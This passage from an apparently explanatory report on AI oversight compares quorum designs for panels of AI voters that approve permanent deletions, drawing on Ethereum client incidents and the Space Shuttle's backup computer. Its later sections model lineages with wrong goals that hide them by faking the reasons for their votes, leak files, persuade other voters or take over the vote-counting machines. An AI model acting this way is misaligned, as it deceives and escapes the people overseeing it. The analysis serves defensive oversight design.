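The company can spread a useful skill without spreading the whole lineage. Forethought suggests experimenting to find the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it the skill, then testing the changed version thoroughly before using it. For instance, if A has discovered that a certain supplier writes the month before the day, the company can write this down as a rule, check it against real contracts and add it to all four master copies, without copying A's preference for freeing storage space. This is much slower than copying A, and it works only for skills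 that somebody can identify and separate from the rest of the model. It also makes the voters slightly more alike, so if the rule is wrong, all four will make the same mistake.

Sometimes a lineage will be so bad that the company has to withdraw it. This is also selection, but people can do it openly and rarely, after looking at the lineage's goals as well as its error rate. They can also choose a replacement that differs from the remaining three, instead of giving the best performer another quarter of the votes.

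The company could apply these strict rules only to instances that vote on permanent deletions, and let the fastest model index files and draft summaries, where mistakes are easy to correct. It would then have to keep the two groups apart, because otherwise the indexing model's popularity could influence which voters the company buys next.

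## Comparing uniform, mixed and diverse populations under a vote

The records company has rules for copying its voters but must still decide how to count their votes. If it runs 600 instances of lineage A, 300 of B and 100 of C, and lets a majority of instances approve a deletion, A's copies can outvote all the others. A date fault in A then deletes archives even if every instance of B and C votes no.

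Equal shares would prevent this, but the extra copies would still add little. A thousand voters split evenly among three models count as about two independent voters under the rule of thumb for correlated votes, if their errors are as correlated as those of the forecasting agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*.

The company should therefore set its quorum by lineage. The copies in each lineage first vote among themselves, which removes most of their random errors, and the lineage then casts one vote. Under the 3f + 1 rule, the system needs four lineages and three approvals to tolerate one lineage that behaves arbitrarily, however many instances each lineage has.

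Voting in two stages loses some information. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, checked all 512 ways nine voters can answer yes or no. If each voter errs independently 20% of the time, a plain majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. If the nine form three groups and each group passes on only its majority verdict, the result is wrong 3.02% of the time. They note that groups can avoid this loss by passing on their vote counts.

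That works well for nine equally independent voters, but less well for lineages. If each group is a lineage and a fault makes all three copies in one of them wrong, the plain majority is wrong 34% of the time and the vote by lineage 20%. The loss on ordinary requests also shrinks as the lineages get more copies, because random errors rarely make most of a large group wrong.

### Approving or blocking a proposal

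Two sound designs may write different but equally good plans for reorganising an archive, and a vote between the plans would then have no winner. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that one voter act as leader and propose an answer for the others to check. As in the Byzantine generals problem, the voters first compare what they received, in case a dishonest leader has sent them different proposals. If too few approve the answer, another voter becomes leader.

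The leader still decides which plans the others vote on. For example, it could propose only plans that free storage space and never one that keeps more files. Rotating the leader role among the lineages limits this power.

The quorum also determines which mistakes are easiest to make. deVadoss and Artzt note that if an alarm needs three of five voters, the system may miss a danger that only one specialised voter can detect. If one voter is enough, any faulty voter can stop the work. They suggest unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a simple majority for routine ones. Unanimity suits deletions, because the company can keep a file while people investigate a refusal, but it would suit an emergency shutdown badly, where doing nothing is the dangerous choice.

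*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested approval votes on changes to cloud computing systems, such as deleting backups or opening a database to the internet. Each panel had two to seven validators, depending on the risk of the change. The system limited how many validators could come from one model family, gave them specialist roles such as security auditor, and let certain specialists veto a change. The validators could not carry out changes. A fixed rule chose the panel, so the agent proposing a change could not pick validators likely to approve it.

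| Who decides | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of using different models, because the one-model panel consisted of copies of a compact model while the diverse panel could also use two much stronger ones. He and Yu generated the test cases from templates and checked the labels themselves. The 0.3% error rate is about two mistakes in 600 trials.

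The validators' roles mattered as well as their models. When all the validators had generic instructions, they approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and refused 15.1% of safe ones. Varying the prompts did little for olympiad mathematics, but here each role may have told a validator which hazard to look for. Removing vetoes from the diverse panel raised its unsafe approvals to 3.7%. In He and Yu's simulations of more strongly correlated failures, the panel's unsafe approvals rose to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 8.4% when the failures were completely correlated.

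*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a task where one model was already very good. Three models each extracted the hazard statements from official web pages on nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 7 of 87 runs, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 30 of 90. A two-of-three vote failed once in 90 runs, much less often than the two weaker models but no less often than GPT-5-mini.

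That one failure happened because a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard statement. The vote counter can itself fail, and adding voters does not make it more reliable. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a vote counter that fails 5% of the time would largely erase the group's advantage over the middle model. The company should test its vote counter as carefully as its models, and treat a missing vote on a deletion as a refusal.

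### Investigating a disagreement

When three lineages approve a deletion and one refuses, the dissenter may have misread the contract, may value old records more than the others do, or may be the only one that is right. The company can keep the file while it narrows down the cause in steps.

1. Run fresh copies of each lineage several times on the same request. If a lineage's answers vary, random error is a likely cause.
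2. Ask each lineage for the facts it relied on, such as the contract's expiry date, and have people or ordinary software check them.
3. Give every lineage the corrected facts and vote again. A lineage that had only misread the date should change its vote.
4. If the disagreement remains, ask the people or system responsible for interpreting the rules to settle the disputed point, and vote again.
5. If one lineage still disagrees, test it on invented cases in which the facts stay the same but the consequences change. For example, the tester can vary how much storage space a deletion would free.

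A pattern across many votes can also help distinguish a preference from an error. If 18 of a lineage's 20 wrong votes favoured deletion, chance is an unlikely explanation. A preference for free space could produce this pattern, but so could a date fault that makes contracts look expired. If the bias disappears once the lineage has the correct dates, the cause was an error.

These tests work less well on a model that hides its goals, because it could claim to have misread a date and then change its vote. A lineage may also persist because the ruling it received was wrong, so a person should read the lineage's reasons before overruling it. deVadoss and Artzt suggest handing decisions to people when the AIs can't agree, and restarting or replacing a voter that deviates from the consensus too often. But the company should first check whether that voter was right.

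Unanimous verdicts need checking too, because voters can share misleading evidence. Krishnamaneni and Kurni modelled nine voters who each err 20% of the time on ordinary requests, but much more often on the 10% of requests where they share such evidence. A checker who errs 2% of the time reviews about a quarter of the verdicts. If the shared evidence misleads each voter 80% of the time, reviewing the closest votes works best and cuts the overall error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%. If it misleads them 90% of the time, almost a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong before review. Reviewing the closest votes then leaves 10.0% of all verdicts wrong, while starting with the unanimous ones leaves 6.7%.

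### Ethereum's separately written clients

Ethereum, a public network that keeps a shared record of payments and contracts, has used design diversity on a large scale for years. Its *validators* deposit the network's currency, ether, and vote on each new batch of transactions, called a block. The network treats a stretch of the record as final once validators with at least two-thirds of the deposited ether have approved it.

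Validators run programs called *clients*. Execution clients process transactions, and consensus clients handle the voting. According to Ethereum's web page *Client diversity*, separate teams write the clients in different programming languages but follow a common specification. In 2016, attackers slowed the dominant execution client, Geth, by making it perform tens of thousands of slow disk operations per block. Other clients didn't have this weakness and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

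Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that on 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running Prysm, a consensus client, became overloaded while checking certain votes from validators that seemed out of date. Validator participation fell as low as 75%. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. New blocks still became final because more than two-thirds of validators kept voting. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without causing trouble.

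A similar overload in May 2023 had worse effects. Prysm had only about 33% of the network, but another client, Teku, had the same weakness, and participation fell to 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second. New blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes on the first day and about an hour on the second. Lighthouse, a third client, kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, notes that Lighthouse's approach would have caused problems if the network had split into many competing versions, the situation Prysm was built to handle.

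In *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, Seri-Levi explains that three separately written clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, were all configured with a wrong contract address after an upgrade to the Holesky test network in February 2025. More than two-thirds of validators used one of the three, and they approved an invalid block. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* describes how this bug made honest validators behave as attackers would. One execution client kept producing valid blocks, but too few validators supported them to make them final. A wrong setting can defeat a vote even among programs that are otherwise very different, as errors in N-version specifications can.

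The invalid block had reached the last stage before becoming final, and consensus clients that followed their normal rules could not return to the correct record. Lighthouse's developers had to add a command to make the program reject that block. Operators of an AI panel need a similar way to overrule a quorum from outside it.

The size of each client's share determines how much damage a fault can do:

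- **Below one-third:** the other clients can continue without it.
- **Above one-third:** a failure can stop new blocks from becoming final.
- **Above two-thirds:** the faulty client can make an invalid block final by itself.

In the last case, validators running correct software reject the block and appear faulty. eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains that if validators on the wrong side fix their software and return, the network will penalise them for voting for two incompatible final records.

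Ethereum's main network has never finalized an invalid block, and *What Happens If We Finalize an Invalid Block?*, an Ethereum planning guide, finds no good solution if it does. The community could cancel every later transaction, including legitimate ones. It could accept the invalid block, which might be tolerable after a small accounting error but not if the block had created billions in ether. Or it could let the penalties for inactive validators reduce the faulty majority's deposits until the correct minority held two-thirds of the remaining deposits, which would take weeks to months. The guide advises keeping every combination of clients below 33%.

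Different clients can also split the network into two versions of the record. Feist (2022), in *Run the majority client at your own peril*, argues that if a client has a critical bug, a split is useful because it shows that something is wrong. With a single client, the community would get no such warning and would still have to undo everything since the bug.

Ethereum has struggled to keep its clients' shares even. It imposes larger penalties when more validators are at fault at once, so running the most popular client is riskier. Prysm still had over 60% of consensus clients in January 2022. After Prysm's failure in December 2025, Lighthouse may have had more than 56%. If validators left Prysm because it had failed, selection brought the network closer to the dangerous two-thirds share. An AI operator can avoid this problem by giving each lineage a fixed vote.

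### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The four main computers in the Space Shuttle's mixed arrangement ran identical IBM software. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that a vote takes three computers, so NASA needed a fourth to keep voting after one failed. Jenkins adds in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* that the computers could not switch one another off. They alerted the astronauts, who decided what to do.

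One software fault could still disable all four computers, so in 1976 NASA decided to load a fifth, identical computer with software from a different company, Rockwell. Rockwell used the same requirements, programming language and compiler as IBM, but a different operating system. The fifth computer had no vote. It followed the flight in the background, and if the astronauts gave it control, they could not switch back.

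Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, describes a simulator session on 30 September 1981 in which all four main computers froze while a crew practised an emergency landing in Spain. The crew switched to the backup about ten seconds later and regained control. The fault had been in the software since before the first flight.

The backup could not have corrected every fault in the main software. In March 1986, testers found one that could leave the small steering jets without fuel after an engine failure, and switching to the backup would not have restored the supply. The fault had been present on 24 missions, though the failure needed to trigger it was unlikely.

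In *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Chevers describes a test in which the main and backup systems agreed closely and both were wrong. To save money, the backup's developers had reused data from the main system's tests. The mistake would not have had a major effect on a flight, but the developers did more of their own analysis afterwards.

The backup also delayed the Shuttle's first launch. On 10 April 1981, the backup failed to synchronise with the main computers about 20 minutes before the planned launch. Engineers first suspected the backup, but the cause was a timing error in the main software that had a 1-in-67 chance of occurring at start-up. NASA launched two days later. The backup had detected a real fault, but Chevers reports that the Shuttle could have flown safely with that fault.

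Using two different designs had also made the delay more likely. IBM's software ran the most urgent task first, whereas Rockwell's backup software ran its tasks in a fixed order, and IBM had to change its software so that the backup could follow it. Garman traced part of the problem to this mismatch and wrote that people in the project still argued about whether the backup had increased overall reliability.

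NASA had planned to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because the main software was still changing. An AI company that regularly updates its main model has a similar reason to keep a different checker. The checker can also be much simpler. The first version of the backup, for landing tests, had only about 12,000 words of code, which made thorough testing possible. According to Jenkins, no flight needed the backup to take over.

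### Comparing the three populations when designs have faults

A simple example shows what the company would gain from each arrangement. Suppose every design has a fault that makes it vote wrongly on 1% of requests, the correlation between any two designs' errors is 0.3, and both figures are the same whether or not a request deserves approval. The copies in each lineage have already voted among themselves, so only the faults they share remain.

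A uniform population approves 1% of the deletions it should refuse, and blocks 1% of those it should approve. In a mixed population where two designs must both approve, a wrong deletion gets through only if both are wrong. By the joint error formula, this happens with probability

0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%.

The second design also blocks some valid deletions. A valid deletion fails if either design is wrong, which happens 1% + 1% − 0.31% = 1.69% of the time.

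In a diverse population of three designs with a two-of-three vote, the majority is wrong if at least two designs are wrong. Each pair is wrong together 0.307% of the time, and the three pairs add up to 0.921%. This sum counts a case in which all three are wrong three times, so

P(majority wrong) = 0.921% − 2 × P(all three wrong).

The chance that all three are wrong could be anywhere from zero to 0.307%, because pairwise figures don't determine it, as Chen proved. The majority is therefore wrong between 0.31% and 0.92% of the time. He and Yu suggest planning for the worst case that fits the measured correlations, which here is barely better than a single design.

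| Population and rule | Wrong deletions approved | Valid deletions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, any number of copies | 1% | 1% |
| Two designs, both must approve | 0.31% | 1.7% |
| Three designs, two must approve | 0.31–0.92% | 0.31–0.92% |
| Three designs, all must approve | 0–0.31% | 2.1–2.4% |
| Four designs, three must approve | 0–0.61% | 0.31–1.8% |

Compared with the uniform population, requiring a second design's approval lowers the rate of wrongful approvals by 0.69 percentage points and raises the rate of wrongful blocks by the same amount. Whether this is better depends on how common wrong requests are and how much harm each mistake does. If one request in 100 deserves refusal, the second approval is worthwhile only if wrongly approving a request does at least 99 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. That could easily be true of a permanent deletion if a blocked request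 waits only a day for review, but it probably isn't true of routine filing.

A stronger correlation makes the second approval less useful, but requiring that approval never increases wrong deletions, because both designs have to be wrong for one to happen. A three-design vote can increase them if the correlation is above about 0.33, because under the worst pattern of shared errors the majority is wrong more often than a single design. The company can check for this by counting wrong majorities in its tests.

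### Adding the risk of wrong goals

Suppose, for illustration, that each design also has a 5% chance of coming out of training with seriously wrong goals. A lineage with wrong goals may vote wrongly whenever that serves those goals, so what matters is how much it can achieve with its votes.

In a uniform population, the chance that every voter has wrong goals is 5%. With three independent designs, the chance that at least one has wrong goals is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, and the chance that a majority do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

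| | Uniform | Mixed (both of two must approve) | Diverse (two of three must approve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one design has wrong goals | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| Enough wrong designs to approve a harmful deletion | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Enough wrong designs to block every deletion | 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% |

The mixed population is best at preventing harmful deletions, but either design can halt the work. The diverse population has almost as little risk of harmful deletions and is much harder to block, although it is the most likely to contain a design with wrong goals. The table counts two wrong designs as dangerous even if their goals differ, because both may vote to delete the same file.

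The three designs may not get wrong goals independently, since different developers use similar data and methods. Suppose the designs share one outcome with probability ρ, so that all have right goals or all have wrong ones, and are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two designs' outcomes is then ρ.

| Correlation | At least one of three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 0.7% |
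| 0.3 | 11.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

In this model, a higher correlation makes the diverse population more like the uniform one, but its majority is never more likely to be wrong than the uniform population's. Under a different pattern of errors, where designs go wrong in pairs but never all together, the chance of a wrong majority can reach 5.0% at a correlation of 0.3.

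As with wrong answers, a vote makes matters worse if each design is more likely than not to have wrong goals. If three independent designs each have an 80% chance of having wrong goals, a majority of them will have wrong goals about 90% of the time.

In a two-of-three vote, one lineage with wrong goals can neither approve nor block anything by itself. But it may still be able to leak files, persuade the other lineages or take over the machines that count the votes. Suppose one wrong lineage does some fraction of the harm that a wrong majority would do. The uniform population has an expected harm of 5, on a scale where 100 is the expected harm when a wrong majority is certain to occur.

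| Harm from one wrong lineage, as a share of the harm from a wrong majority | Expected harm with three independent designs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 32% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 14.3 |

The uniform population is better than the diverse one if one wrong lineage can do more than about a third as much harm as a wrong majority. In the shared-outcome model, this threshold is the same at every correlation below 1, because the harm is the same in both populations when the designs share an outcome. For the mixed population the threshold is half, counting blocked work as part of the harm. A company whose voters can only vote is probably well below these thresholds. If a single AI could seize control of the whole institution, as in the worst cases for a singleton, adding designs would add ways for that to happen.

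**Selection.** The figures so far assume that each lineage keeps its vote. Suppose instead that the three designs are independent, but one lineage eventually replaces the others. The table shows the chance that voters with wrong goals end up in control.

| How control is decided | Chance of wrong goals in control |
|---|---|
| Each lineage keeps one vote | 0.7% |
| One lineage takes over, and any wrong one is half as likely to do so as any right one | 3.1% |
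| One lineage takes over by luck | 5% |
| One lineage takes over, and any wrong one is twice as likely to do so as any right one | 7.4% |
| A wrong lineage always takes over if there is one | 14.3% |

If one lineage takes over by luck, the risk is the same as if the company had chosen one design at the start, so it would have paid for three designs and lost all the protection they gave against wrong goals. If selection favours wrong goals even slightly, the uniform population is safer from the beginning. If people can recognise wrong goals and select against them, diversity keeps some of its advantage, though less than when every lineage keeps its vote.

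Counting votes by lineage protects against one lineage gaining more votes as it gradually grows, because a lineage that grows to make up most of the instances still has only one vote in three. It gains a second vote only if the company replaces another lineage with copies of it, or retrains another lineage until the two vote the same way.
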